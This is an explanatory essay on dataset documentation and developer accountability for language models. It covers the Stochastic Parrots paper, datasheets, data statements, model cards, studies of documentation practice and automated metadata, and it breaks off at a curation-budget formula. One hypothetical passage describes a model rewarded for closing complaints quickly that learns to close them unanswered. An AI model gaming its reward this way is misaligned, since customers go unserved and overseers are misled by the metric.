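# Dataset documentation and developer accountability as remedies for the harms of language models

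## Where the stochastic parrots paper locates harm, and what it recommends

Dataset documentation means recording what a dataset contains, where it came from and what it is suitable for. Developer accountability means that the organisation that builds a computer system must explain its conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Researchers have proposed both as remedies for the harms of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

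*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) makes the best-known case for dataset documentation and developer accountability. It traces the harms of language models to text that nobody had examined, and to the people who gathered that text and deployed the resulting systems. Emily Bender, a linguist, and her coauthor Angelina McMillan-Major worked at the University of Washington. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, also coauthors, had led research on AI ethics at Google. The paper uses "stochastic parrot" to mean a language model seen as a system that recombines linguistic forms from its training data by probability, without reference to meaning.

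### How developers train a language model

A language model is a program that estimates how likely a token (a word, part of a word or single character) is, given the text around it. Most commonly, the model takes the tokens so far and returns a probability for every token that might come next, $p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$. To produce a passage, a computer picks a token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

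Claude Shannon proposed the idea of a language model in 1949, and by the early 1980s engineers had working versions in speech recognisers and translation systems. Those models usually looked back over five words or fewer. The models that worried Bender and colleagues use a newer design, the Transformer, which takes in much longer passages, and they were growing fast. Their table lists Google's BERT under 2019, with 340 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and 16 gigabytes of training text. Switch-C, from early 2021, had 1.57 trillion parameters and 745 gigabytes of text.

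Developers now train language models in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model predicts the next token in a very large body of text, the corpus, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters to make the real token more probable. Everything after that is post-training, which includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning adjusts the model further on a much smaller set of examples, often ones that people wrote or picked to show the behaviour they want. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

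The difference matters a good deal for documentation. Pretraining and fine-tuning use text that somebody could in principle read. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts, and the scoring rule shapes what it learns. Bender and colleagues discussed pretraining and fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning.

### From the person who writes to the person who reads

Their argument follows text from its writers, through the machinery of collection, to the people who read what a model makes of it.

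The range of people represented in training text first narrows before any automated processing. Younger people and people in rich countries use the internet more than others do, so they supply more of its text. Particular sites draw on a still narrower group. OpenAI built the corpus for GPT-2, the forerunner of the models in ChatGPT, by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to. A 2016 Pew survey found that 67% of Reddit's users in the United States were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Wikipedia articles are also common in such corpora, and recent surveys found that only 8.8–15% of the site's editors were women or girls. Harassment drives some people away altogether. One ethnographer documented several cases on Twitter in which people who had received death threats lost their accounts while the senders kept theirs.

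GPT-2's corpus contained pages that Reddit users linked to, so the Reddit survey figures describe the people who chose the pages, and the people who wrote them may have been rather different.

A crawler then finds pages by following links from pages it already has, so it can easily miss a site with few links. Bender and colleagues give the example of older people in the United States and Britain who blog about age discrimination. Some older adults prefer blogs to the big social media sites for sensitive subjects, and a crawler is less likely to reach a community like theirs than a blog with more incoming and outgoing links.

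Developers then filter the crawled pages because many are junk. For GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI started from Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, and trained a classifier to keep the documents most similar to GPT-2's corpus. The choices of Reddit's users thus shaped the selection a second time. The filter reportedly did well at removing unintelligible pages, but nobody measured what else it removed. Another corpus, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, excludes every page that contained any of about 400 words on a list of obscenities. Most of the words concern sex, but a few are racial slurs or white supremacist terms. Such a filter may well remove pornography and some hate speech, but it also removes pages by and for LGBTQ people that use the word "twink", including some text in which they describe themselves on their own terms.

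Bender and colleagues conclude from this that white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views are more common in the training data than in the general population. This is a reasonable inference, but they do not measure how often such views appear. Their figures concern who takes part online and which pages survive filtering.

A corpus also stays fixed while language changes. As the Black Lives Matter movement grew, Wikipedia's editors covered shootings of Black people more fully and more quickly, and wrote or revised articles about earlier shootings. A model trained on the older text keeps the older framing until someone pays to retrain it, a risk the paper calls "value-lock".

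Pretraining fits the model to the text that remains. One team found that BERT associated phrases about people with disabilities with more negative words than it did other phrases, and that gun violence, homelessness and drug addiction were overrepresented in texts about mental illness. Another team found 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites and 63,000 from Reddit forums that Reddit had since banned in GPT-2's training data. The same team also got models like GPT-3 to produce toxic sentences from non-toxic prompts. These findings match patterns in the output to patterns in the corpus, which is weaker evidence that the corpus causes the output than changing the corpus and seeing the output change.

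Bender and colleagues argued that testing a finished model for bias does not remove the need to address its training data. Automatic measures of toxicity are unreliable. The widely used Perspective API, for example, gives higher toxicity scores to sentences that merely mention some marginalised groups. An auditor also has to know beforehand which groups to test for. The studies the paper drew on mostly started from categories in American discrimination law, which will miss people mistreated on other grounds in other societies.

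The last link is the reader. People interpret a text by forming a rough picture of its writer, including what the writer believes and what the two of them both know, even when the writer is absent or a stranger. According to the paper, they do the same with a language model's output, although there is no person behind it, so they supply part of the coherence they find. Several harms follow. Readers absorb stereotypes or encounter ones aimed at them. An extremist group can fill a message board with invented sympathisers, a use of GPT-3 that two researchers had already tried. Synthetic text also goes back onto the web, where the next crawler collects it.

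In the paper's most concrete case, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after software translated his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, as "attack them" in Hebrew. Bender and colleagues note that the man did mean something by his original words, but the translation misled the police because it was fluent enough to pass for his own writing. More generally, they argue that synthetic text can enter a conversation "without any person or entity being accountable for it".

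Two of the paper's concerns do not depend on a reader's mistake. One is that outsiders can extract personal details that a model has memorised from its corpus. The other, which the paper puts first, is environmental. It cites an estimate that one training procedure emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person is responsible for about five tonnes a year.

### The inference from parrots to remedies

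Bender and colleagues argue from a view about what models are to a view about what to do. Their argument can be reconstructed in four steps, though they do not number them.

1. A language model's output is recombined linguistic form. No intention to communicate lies behind it.
2. So when the output does harm, the harm must have entered somewhere else: through the data, through the people who built and deployed the system, or through a reader who took the text for somebody's word.
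3. The place to prevent harm is the place where it enters.
4. So developers should examine and document the data, builders and deployers should plan ahead and answer for the results, and readers should be able to tell synthetic text from a person's.

Bender had already argued for the first premise in a 2020 paper with Alexander Koller. She asked readers to imagine an intelligent octopus that has access only to the form of human messages. However clever it is, she argued, it can learn only patterns in form. Languages pair form with meaning, and a language model's training data contain only the form. The 2021 paper adds some experimental support. When researchers altered language-understanding tests to remove accidental cues, they found that the models had been relying on those cues.

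The field has changed a great deal since these arguments appeared. Quanta Magazine (2025) recalled that its 2019 report on BERT never used the phrase "large language model", and that five and a half years later such models were everywhere. Developers now put models through extensive post-training, much of it reinforcement learning, and set them up as agents that carry out tasks with tools. A sceptic about the first premise can argue that the octopus thought experiment is therefore out of date, because when a program runs a model's code and scores it by whether it works, something besides the form of human text shapes the model. A defender can reply that a score is not a communicative intention either. The dispute continues, and Bender has taken part publicly. Bender's *Media* page lists an account of a 2025 debate under the title "The Great Chatbot Debate: Do They Really Understand?"

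In May 2026 she clarified that "stochastic parrot" is a description, not an empirical hypothesis, and that her target is what people do. The first point explains why new test results have not changed her mind, since a high score does not refute a description of how a system produces text. But that defense does not cover everything in the 2021 paper, which also states that a model's output is not grounded in "any model of the world". Experiments can provide evidence about whether a trained network represents facts about the world that its text describes.

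Ray and Guest (2026), in *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, are impatient both with critics who use the parrot metaphor to dismiss language models and with those who soften their criticism as the models improve. They think critics should ask in what sense the models work and who is harmed.

The case for documenting datasets depends less than one might expect on the premise that language models do not understand language. The paper's main documentation tools are datasheets, in which the makers of a dataset answer set questions about it, and data statements, which record whose language a dataset contains. Both date from 2018, three years before the paper, and the reasons for using them apply to any system that learns from data. Someone who believes that a chatbot understands every word it produces can still want to know what it learned from and who is accountable when it is wrong.

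A system can do damage without meaning anything, and the damage need not come from its data. Suppose that a developer rewards a model for closing customer complaints quickly, and it learns to close them unanswered. This harm can still be attributed to the people who built the system, which is consistent with the paper's premise. But no datasheet for the corpus would have warned of it, so dataset documentation, the remedy the paper discusses at greatest length, does not address it.

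### What the paper recommends

The recommendations stand mostly in two places, at the end of the discussion of training data and in a closing section on ways forward.

- Budget for curation and documentation at the start of a project, and collect only as much data as that budget can document.
- Decide what to put into a corpus instead of scraping everything and weeding it afterwards, and seek out communities that the web underrepresents.
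- Record why the makers chose the data and how they collected them, who is likely to use the model, and who stands to suffer if it errs or someone misuses it.
- Weigh the money and energy a model will take before deciding to build it, and count efficiency when judging the result.
- Put less effort into leaderboard scores and more into finding out how models achieve them.
- Hold pre-mortems and use value sensitive design before the team has committed itself.
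- Where large models do serve people well, treat them as a technology with good and bad uses, and look into watermarks that would make synthetic text detectable and into policies to govern it.

A pre-mortem is a planning exercise, borrowed from business, in which team members imagine that their project has already failed and work backwards to the causes. Before releasing a translation tool, for example, they might suppose that the police had arrested a user over a mistranslated greeting. They would then ask why the officers saw no sign of doubt in the translation and no copy of the original, and whether a different design would have shown them both. Starting from the failure makes it easier for people to raise risks, and alternatives to the current plan, that an ordinary progress meeting tends to pass over. Bender and colleagues also saw it as a way to get researchers to consider worst cases,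 in a field used to reporting average scores and hand-picked successes.

Value sensitive design is a family of methods for finding out whom a technology will affect and building it around what they care about. Its practitioners distinguish direct stakeholders, who use the system, from indirect stakeholders, who are affected by other people's use of it. In the translation case, the officer is a direct stakeholder and the man who wrote the post is an indirect one, so a company that surveyed only its users would never hear from him. The methods include cards that prompt designers to think about long-term effects, written scenarios of a product in use, and panels of people with first-hand experience of the issue. These methods take time, and Bender and colleagues wanted them used early because researchers who are deeply committed to an idea are less likely to change course when evidence of harm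 appears.

Nearly all of these recommendations are addressed to researchers, who may choose whether to follow them. *Stochastic Parrots*, a comment in the London Review of Books, identified this problem, arguing that the paper prescribes a more ethical way of working rather than state regulation or better algorithms, and that it is hard to see how this could come about in a field dominated by large, ruthless companies. The paper's own history gives the objection some force. A pre-publication check seems to have alarmed Google's management, who suggested changes. Gebru resisted. Google says she then resigned, in December 2020; she says the company sacked her. Soon afterwards it suspended Mitchell, who appears on the published paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell".

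The stochastic parrots paper covers accountability in less depth than data. According to the paper, documentation "allows for potential accountability". "Potential" is the right word, because a datasheet gives a regulator, a court or a journalist something to hold a developer to, but does not create the regulator or the court. The paper has little on who should judge a developer or what should follow from an unfavorable judgment. Its discussion of regulation is limited to one open question, whether policy could effectively govern the use of these models.

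### The pause letter and the people behind the data

Two years later the authors had reason to be more definite. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its signatories feared that laboratories were racing to build "digital minds" that no one, including their makers, could understand, predict or reliably control, and that people might lose control of their civilisation as a result. They also worried about propaganda and job losses. They wanted developers to use the pause to write shared safety protocols under outside audit, and they asked governments for new regulators, liability for harm caused by AI, and systems to track provenance and watermark synthetic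 material. They cited about a dozen works as evidence of "profound risks to society and humanity", listing the stochastic parrots paper first and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* second.

Gebru, Mitchell and their co-authors objected within days to the letter calling for an AI pause, which had cited their paper. In the *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the "AI pause" letter*, published by the DAIR Institute, which Gebru founded, they held that the harms of "so-called AI" are already present and "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". They said regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including those on provenance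 and watermarking, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, and that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

Part of this disagreement is about priorities, and one can side with Mitchell on those without dismissing the fear expressed in the letter. The two sides are closer on causes than they sounded. People could lose control of a system that doesn't mean what it writes, if it acts in ways its makers did not foresee and cannot stop. Others can hold a company responsible for releasing such a system, as the four authors would want. The real disagreement is over documentation, because even with a full record of the corpus, the company might not have been able to predict what its system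 would do.

Bender has held the same position since 2023. Bender and Inie (2026), in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, recommend wording that assigns agency to the people who use a system rather than to the system itself. This is partly about accountability, because "the chatbot lied to a customer" leaves out the company that deployed the chatbot.

Bender has also widened the list of people whose conduct is at issue. In a June 2026 interview with Gwendolyn Rak for *IEEE Spectrum*, she reportedly named labour practices as the 2021 paper's main omission. The paper does not discuss the workers who label data and rate a model's answers. In a lecture that February, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, Bender (2026) covered them under the heading "ghost work" and told her audience to ask of any AI product how its makers had treated the data workers.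 One of her examples was ChatGPT Health, for which, by OpenAI's account, 260 physicians had annotated 600,000 of the model's outputs. Such judgments are part of post-training and shape what patients read, but a datasheet for the pretraining corpus would not mention them.

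## Datasheets and data statements: what they ask and whether they help

Every electronic component comes with a datasheet that lists its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses, so an engineer can choose between two capacitors without taking either apart. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed the same for datasets in *Datasheets for Datasets*. They circulated a first draft in March 2018 and spent roughly two years revising the questions. They tried the questions on two widely used datasets, gave them to product teams at two large American technology companies, and noted where the questions failed.

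### The seven groups of questions

The datasheet questions cover a dataset from the decision to create it through its maintenance after release. Many include follow-up prompts because Gebru and colleagues wanted to discourage simple yes-or-no answers.

The short opening group of questions, on motivation, includes "For what purpose was the dataset created?" and "Who funded the creation of the dataset?" The answer about funding lets a reader see whose interests the work might have served.

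Composition is the longest group of questions. It covers how many instances there are (an instance is one item, such as a document or a photograph) and whether they are a sample of something larger. Makers also answer "Are there any errors, sources of noise, or redundancies in the dataset?" If the data concern people, makers answer further questions, such as "Does the dataset identify any subpopulations (e.g., by age, gender)?" and whether a reader could identify individuals. Gebru and colleagues advise reading "concern people" broadly enough to include any text that a person wrote, which covers practically every corpus for a language model.

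The third group covers the collection process. Makers record who gathered the data and how much those people were paid. Makers also answer "Were the individuals in question notified about the data collection?" and a matching question about whether those people agreed to it and to the use of their data. If they answer yes, they provide the exact wording of the notice or consent request and describe any way for people to withdraw consent later.

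The next questions cover preprocessing, cleaning and labelling. Makers state whether they kept the raw data and answer the question "Is the software that was used to preprocess/clean/label the data available?" Users need these answers because processing can make data useless for some purposes. If the makers have reduced each text to counts of how often each word appears, for example, nobody can use the result to study word order.

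The questions about uses include "Has the dataset been used for any tasks already?" and "Are there tasks for which the dataset should not be used?" Those about distribution cover when and how others will get the data, under what licence, and whether export controls apply. The last group, on maintenance, includes "Is there an erratum?" and questions about whom to contact and what will happen to older versions of the dataset.

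Questions about law and ethics used to have their own section in the datasheet. Gebru and colleagues moved them to the relevant stages of the work because product teams were more likely to answer them there. On the advice of lawyers, they also replaced explicit questions about regulatory compliance with factual ones, so a dataset's creator now records whether people consented and leaves the legal judgement to someone else.

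When makers read and answer the questions matters as much as how they word the answers. They should read the questions before collecting any data. They then answer those on composition and collection once they have the data, those on processing once they have processed it, and those on distribution and maintenance before they share it with anyone else, including another team in the same company. If a maker first reads the question about consent on the day of release, it is too late to draw up a consent form, and the maker can only answer "no".

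### What a datasheet is for, and what it cannot do

Gebru and colleagues intended datasheets mainly for the people who create datasets and the people who use them. Answering the questions is meant to make creators think about their assumptions, the risks and the likely consequences of use, and the answers are meant to help users pick a suitable dataset and avoid misusing it. Gebru and colleagues also expected datasheets to be useful to policymakers, journalists and the people whose data a dataset contains.

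Either benefit can occur without the other. A team might change its plans because of a question and then never share the finished datasheet. A stranger might find a datasheet useful even though its author filled it in without thinking. Gebru and colleagues stated that the process "is not intended to be automated". They granted that automatic documentation is convenient, but said it defeats the aim of getting makers to reflect.

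Another caveat, that a datasheet is not "verification or proof of a dataset's composition", appears in a January 2020 draft by Gebru and colleagues (2020) but not in the later text. The comparison with electronics is weakest here, because international standards set tests for electronic components and a component's datasheet reports results, whereas a dataset's makers give their own account, which nobody has to check.

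Datasheets have other limits. Makers cannot foresee every use of their data. They often need to know who belongs to a group to check whether a dataset treats it unfairly, and privacy concerns may rightly prevent this. Datasheets also take time to write. The 2020 draft adds that a datasheet may expose a company to legal risk or reveal proprietary information, which is a reason to expect deliberately vague datasheets from the companies with the most to disclose.

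Some information about a dataset cannot be recovered later. As an example, Gebru and colleagues wrote a datasheet for a well-known collection of 2,000 film reviews, which they chose partly because its creators had documented it unusually well. They still had to answer "Unknown" to several questions, including who collected the reviews, what the collectors were paid, how long the collection took place, and whether there was an ethical review. Outsiders will seldom be able to reconstruct such facts for datasets that are larger and less carefully documented.

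### Data statements and the people behind the words

Bender was working on a similar idea at the same time with Batya Friedman, who had helped to develop value sensitive design. In *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (2018), Bender and Friedman worried about systems that developers build from one population's language and then use on another's. Speech recognisers, for instance, work better for speakers who resemble the people in the training data. Surveys of conferences held in 2009 and 2015 found that between 33% and 81% of papers did not even name the language they studied, which always appeared to be English.

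A datasheet records which subpopulations a dataset identifies. A data statement describes the people who produced the language, whether or not the dataset labels them. The 2018 schema had nine elements:

- the curation rationale: which texts the makers chose, and why
- the language variety
- the demographics of the speakers
- the demographics of the annotators
- the speech situation
- the characteristics of the texts, such as genre and topic
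- the quality of any recordings
- anything else that matters
- data statements for any older datasets that went into this one.

"Speaker" here includes anyone who wrote or used sign language. Dataset makers report how many speakers there are, whether any have disordered speech, and the speakers' age, gender, race or ethnicity, native language and socioeconomic status. They also identify the language variety with a standard tag and a prose description. For example, the tag "yue-Hant-HK" stands for Hong Kong Cantonese in traditional characters, and the description might add that the writers also speak Mandarin.

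Data statements describe annotators, the people who add labels or transcriptions, in a separate element because their experience of language affects what they perceive in it. One of Bender and Friedman's sample statements covers labels for about 19,000 tweets, made for research on hate speech. The researchers who created that dataset compared crowdworkers with expert annotators, and chose the experts for their attitudes to intersectional feminism. A developer who trains a moderation filter on those labels will want to know how the experts were chosen, whether or not he or she agrees with the choice.

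The full statement goes with the dataset, and a summary of 60 to 100 words goes into each paper that uses it. Bender and Friedman conceded that people who build datasets from web text may not be able to give precise demographics.

Practitioners then helped with the revision. McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman (2024), in *Data Statements*, describe an online workshop in May 2020 at which 38 practitioners from 16 countries worked on statements for 29 datasets. Just over half of those datasets were in varieties of English, the best-documented language, even though the group was deliberately international. McMillan-Major and colleagues next compared their draft with the datasheet questions and filled the gaps. The second version of the schema came out in 2021.

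McMillan-Major and Bender (2024) set out version 3 of the data statement in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*. It has 17 elements, and several cover the same ground as a datasheet, such as ethical review, distribution and maintenance. The larger change is that the guide is now also a planning tool. It advises dataset makers to draft the statement before they collect data, and to consult the communities concerned about which demographic categories make sense. Makers who know their annotators' backgrounds can look for people who match the language users or, if that isn't feasible, write annotation guidelines that take the differences into account.

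The guide is also stricter about wording. "American English" is too vague, so makers should specify the variety, such as "Northeastern American English". If nobody knows the speakers' demographics, the makers should say so in the statement. Surveys of a relevant population, such as Wikipedia's editors, are a better basis for an estimate than software that guesses gender from names. For a dataset of synthetic text, the makers should describe the people whose language went into the generating model if they can find out, which will rarely be possible for text from a commercial chatbot.

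Model cards apply the same idea to the finished model. Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and colleagues at Google proposed them in 2019 as a complement to datasheets. A model card gives a model's developer, date, version, type and intended uses, the measures its developers used to judge it, and how its performance varies. If a datasheet shows that few older people appear in a speech dataset, the model card should show whether a recogniser trained on it makes more mistakes with older voices. Model cards therefore provide more direct evidence about harm, but a poor result doesn't show where the problem came from.

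### Five thousand dialogues and a crawl of the web

Two hypothetical companies are each building a dataset. One, a broadband company, collects 5,000 written dialogues between its customers and staff for a chatbot that will handle questions about bills. The other crawls the web to pretrain a general-purpose language model. They might answer six datasheet questions as follows.

| Question | Customer-service dialogues | Web crawl |
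|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To fine-tune a chatbot that answers questions about bills | To pretrain a general-purpose language model |
| Number of instances | 5,000 dialogues, one per customer | 2.1 billion pages |
| Subpopulations | By age, from account records: 22% of customers are 18–34, 51% are 35–64 and 27% are 65 or over | Unknown. The crawler stored addresses and text, not facts about the writers |
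| Notification | Yes. A notice appeared above the chat window, and the datasheet reproduces it | No. The company does not know who wrote most pages and cannot contact them |
| Consent | 5,061 customers agreed. Later 61 withdrew, and the company deleted their dialogues | No. The company asked nobody |
| Tasks to avoid | Deciding who deserves a refund, because the dialogues show only what staff happened to grant | The company can name a few, but has no full list of uses to check |

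The web company cannot answer some of the questions in full because its crawler never gathered the facts. Size alone is not the obstacle, since a program can count two billion pages as reliably as a clerk can count 5,000 dialogues, and the purpose fits on one line in both columns. The company can truthfully write "no" under notification and consent, but it then has nothing to describe under the follow-up questions about wording and withdrawal, and later work cannot change that. In their 2020 draft, Gebru and colleagues acknowledged that makers of scraped datasets may have "no way of acquiring demographic information from individuals or requesting their consent".

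When the demographics of individual writers are unknown, figures for the group sometimes help. Nobody has demographic details for each writer in the Enron emails, a standard research dataset from the collapsed energy company, but there is information about the company's workforce as a whole. A web crawl covers millions of sites, and most have no comparable information about their writers.

The company also asked only its customers for consent to use the dialogues, although half of the people typing were its own staff. A manager who read the question about consent before collection would probably have noticed. A data statement would reveal a different problem. If the customers live in Glasgow and the staff in Manila, the chatbot will learn its replies from people writing in a second language to people using Scots expressions. Whoever labelled the dialogues "angry" or "satisfied" may have known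 only one of those ways of writing.

### Whether datasheets help the people who read them

In July 2020, Karen Boyd ran a randomised experiment on datasheets, described in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (Boyd, 2020). In it, 23 machine-learning engineers and students thought aloud for about 25 minutes while they worked on an unfamiliar problem. A jewellery chain wanted to detect faces in its shops, then to recognise repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. The participants received 171 photographs, which Boyd had selected so that about 71% showed men and 89% showed people who appeared to be white. Eleven participants, picked at random, also received a datasheet.

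Seven of the eleven participants with a datasheet raised an ethical problem without prompting, compared with four of the twelve without one. Boyd had feared that participants would ignore the datasheet, but ten of the eleven opened it. Four of the seven who raised a problem without prompting raised their first one while reading the datasheet.

The result fits what Gebru and colleagues hoped for, but it is weak evidence. With groups this small, Fisher's exact test shows that a gap at least this lopsided would appear by chance about one time in five even if datasheets had no effect. Boyd had also chosen a task full of ethical problems, and her datasheet disclosed two of them. The sessions took place during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when race and policing were on many people's minds.

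The engineers' comments are perhaps more informative than the count. One engineer skimmed the datasheet, joking that most of it was irrelevant, then reached the answer that nobody had analysed the dataset's impact on the people in it and said, "Alright, now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable." Others noticed problems while reading technical answers, such as those about how the makers had sampled the photographs. This fits Bender and Friedman's view that a plain description of the data can prompt ethical thought without an explicit question about ethics. All four engineers who considered replacing the dataset had the datasheet.

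The datasheet may also have given false comfort. One engineer took its mere existence as a sign that "some of the concerns about the data use have obviously been aired". That engineer still went on to examine the ethical issues at greater length than any other, but a busier one might have looked no further.

Boyd interviewed each engineer after the session and ended by asking directly about ethical or legal issues. By the end of the interviews, all twelve engineers without a datasheet had named at least one issue, as had ten of the eleven who were given a datasheet. The eleventh had never opened it. If the goal is only to get engineers to notice a problem, asking them may work about as well as giving them a long document, and Boyd suggests that organisations try asking. A datasheet is more useful afterwards, when an engineer needs to know where the photographs came from before deciding what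 to do.

The experiment tested people who read a datasheet that Boyd had written herself, so it provides no evidence about whether filling in a datasheet changes what a dataset's makers do.

### How people fill them in

Interviews with dataset makers are less encouraging. Heger and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, interviewed 14 practitioners at one large technology company and had them answer questions taken from datasheets. The practitioners' existing documentation was mostly ad hoc. They had trouble working out what someone unfamiliar with the data would need to know, and they did not connect the questions with the responsible use of AI. They also wanted as much automation as possible. The sample is too small and narrow to represent the industry, but hostility to datasheets is unlikely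 to explain the findings, because two of the people who designed datasheets, Hanna Wallach and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, worked on the study.

Larger studies have counted documents on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024) examined all 24,065 datasets that the site hosted on 16 March 2023. It analysed 7,433 dataset cards, which are the site's shorter counterpart to datasheets, or about three cards for every ten datasets. About 84% of the section titles in those cards matched one of the 27 titles that the site's community suggests. People who write cards evidently follow the template's headings, but a heading counts as a match even if there is nothing useful under it.

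*What's documented in AI?* (2024), a study by researchers at Stanford and Hugging Face, analysed 32,111 model cards. Most of the heavily downloaded models had a card, but some cards were much more informative than others. The researchers also added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had sparse cards or none, and found a moderate association with higher weekly downloads. This gives developers a selfish reason to write documentation, but it doesn't show whether the people who downloaded the models used them more safely.

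Both studies describe the site as it was some years ago. More recently, Peng, Heyn and Horkoff (2025), in *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements*, read ten model cards and ten datasheets sentence by sentence, looking for information that a software engineer could turn into system requirements. They found plenty of it, along with repetition and uneven detail. Because they sought out high-quality examples, their findings show what good documentation can contain but provide little evidence of what is typical.

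Academic conferences have more leverage than a website because they can reject a paper. The Datasets and Benchmarks track of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has encouraged datasheets and data statements since it began in 2021 and later added firmer rules. Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2025), in *Datasheets Aren't Enough*, found that two other leading conferences, ICML and ICLR, required no datasheet or checklist, and that the main computer-vision conferences did not appear to promote them. They argue that where rules exist, authors often write something vague and reviewers lack the time or guidance to interpret it.

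Their deeper complaint is that a datasheet describes a dataset without measuring its quality. One evasive line can complete an answer just as three careful paragraphs can. They propose DataRubrics, a set of ten dimensions with defined categories that a person or a language model can apply to a dataset paper. The dimensions include where the data came from, who annotated them, what guidelines the annotators had and how the results were checked. Whoever applies the rubric must give reasons and cite the relevant passage.

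Experts used the rubric on 100 NeurIPS submissions. Guidelines for annotation or collection were about as common in rejected papers as in accepted ones. Winata and colleagues take this to mean that the conference's policy influences everyone who submits, but the pattern would be the same if reviewers paid little attention to the guidelines. When Winata and colleagues rechecked 100 of the experts' annotations with help from a language model, 26% were wrong, even though a second expert had already reviewed them. The experts often mistook human-written annotations for a model's, and the automatic assessments had similar trouble. The papers probably contribute to these errors by not making clear whether people or software labelled the data.

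### Metadata that software can read

Datasheets and data statements are prose, so a search engine can't easily pick out every dataset whose makers obtained consent. Croissant, a format that an industry and academic working group developed, puts such facts into named fields in a structured file. As used in *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026), the current version has 30 fields. Ten are basic, such as the name, creator and licence. The other 20 concern responsible AI, including the dataset's limitations and how and when its makers collected and annotated the data. The large platforms Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML support the format, and NeurIPS required the responsible-AI fields for all dataset submissions in 2026.

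Arda and colleagues conducted the most recent study of what dataset makers document. They examined 602 papers that introduce datasets, mostly popular ones from Hugging Face, and checked which of the 30 fields each paper covers. The papers covered 19.2 fields on average, or 64%. More than 99% give a name, a description and a creator, and more than 90% discuss uses and limitations, but fewer than a quarter state when the makers collected the data or what is missing from it.

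People checked the entries behind these figures for only 102 of the papers, and a language model alone produced the rest. Arda and colleagues also counted a field as empty if the information was missing from the paper, even when it appeared on the dataset's web page.

They then tested how well language models could fill in the fields by reading the papers. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reading each paper in one pass, scored 0.709 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Systems that divided the work among several model calls did worse. On the responsible-AI fields, they left blank between 10.9% and 14.8% of the entries for which the paper did contain an answer, compared with 2.4% for the single pass. Developers have since released stronger models, so the best score would probably be higher today. The benchmark is also biased toward Claude models, because an earlier one drafted the reference answers.

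Human checkers faulted that earlier model's drafts more often for incomplete answers (43% of the faults) and information in the wrong place (19.5%) than for things the model had made up (under 10%).

### Should software write the documentation?

The main argument for automating documentation is the number of datasets. Arda and colleagues count more than 500,000 public datasets on Hugging Face, with over 32,000 new ones a month in 2025, and conclude that people cannot document them all by hand. This is convincing for the backlog, since many of the people who made those datasets have moved on. It is less convincing for new datasets, because their makers know them better than anyone else and could answer the questions, but they lack a reason to spend the time.

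Gebru and colleagues' objection, conversely, applies mainly to new datasets, because reflection can change a dataset only while somebody is still making it. For an old dataset, a machine-written summary is better than nothing, since it displaces little useful reflection. But if a model drafts a new dataset's datasheet from the finished paper, it is too late for the datasheet to affect what the makers collected or whom they asked.

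It is unclear how much is lost when automation skips the reflection. Boyd's experiment studied readers rather than makers, and the practitioners whom Heger and colleagues interviewed answered the questions without seeing their ethical point. The objection to automation therefore rests on a benefit that is plausible but unproven. Makers still need to think, however, even when the documentation is automated. In Arda and colleagues' tests, scores fell steadily as papers became less well documented, while the length of the paper made no measurable difference. In the 102 papers that people checked, 35.6% of the responsible-AI entries had no answer in the paper, so a better model could only leave them blank more reliably.

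A common compromise is for the model to write a draft and the maker to correct it, but people may accept a draft because it is plausible. Arda and colleagues had ten papers annotated a second time, starting from a different model's drafts, and the results suggested that the original drafts had slightly biased the reference answers toward what the drafts said. Authors facing a conference deadline are likely to check drafts less strictly than those annotators, who had volunteered to find mistakes.

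It seems more sensible to divide the questions by whether the files contain the answer. Software can count instances, find duplicates and identify languages from the files, and platforms such as Hugging Face already generate some structural metadata this way. The makers have to explain why they chose these texts, what they paid the annotators and whether anyone consented, because those facts lie outside the files. Software could still help by prompting the makers with those questions before collection starts, which would serve the purpose that Gebru and colleagues were defending.

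Automation can also check some of a datasheet's claims, an advantage the objection does not account for. A datasheet is only its maker's word, as the 2020 draft conceded. A program that inspects the files can find that a dataset said to contain 5,000 dialogues has only 4,200, or that one described as English is one-tenth Spanish. It cannot detect a false claim of consent, which somebody has to check by asking to see the consent forms.

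## Documentation debt, curation budgets and audits of web-scale data

Developers who crawl the web without keeping records end up with datasets that are undocumented and too large to document afterwards, a problem Bender and colleagues call documentation debt. To prevent it, they want developers to set a documentation budget first and "only collect as much data as can be thoroughly documented within that budget".

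### What the rule would cost

Written as an inequality, the rule limits the number of documents N that a developer may collect to the documentation budget B divided by the cost c of documenting each one:

$$N \le \frac{B}{c}$$

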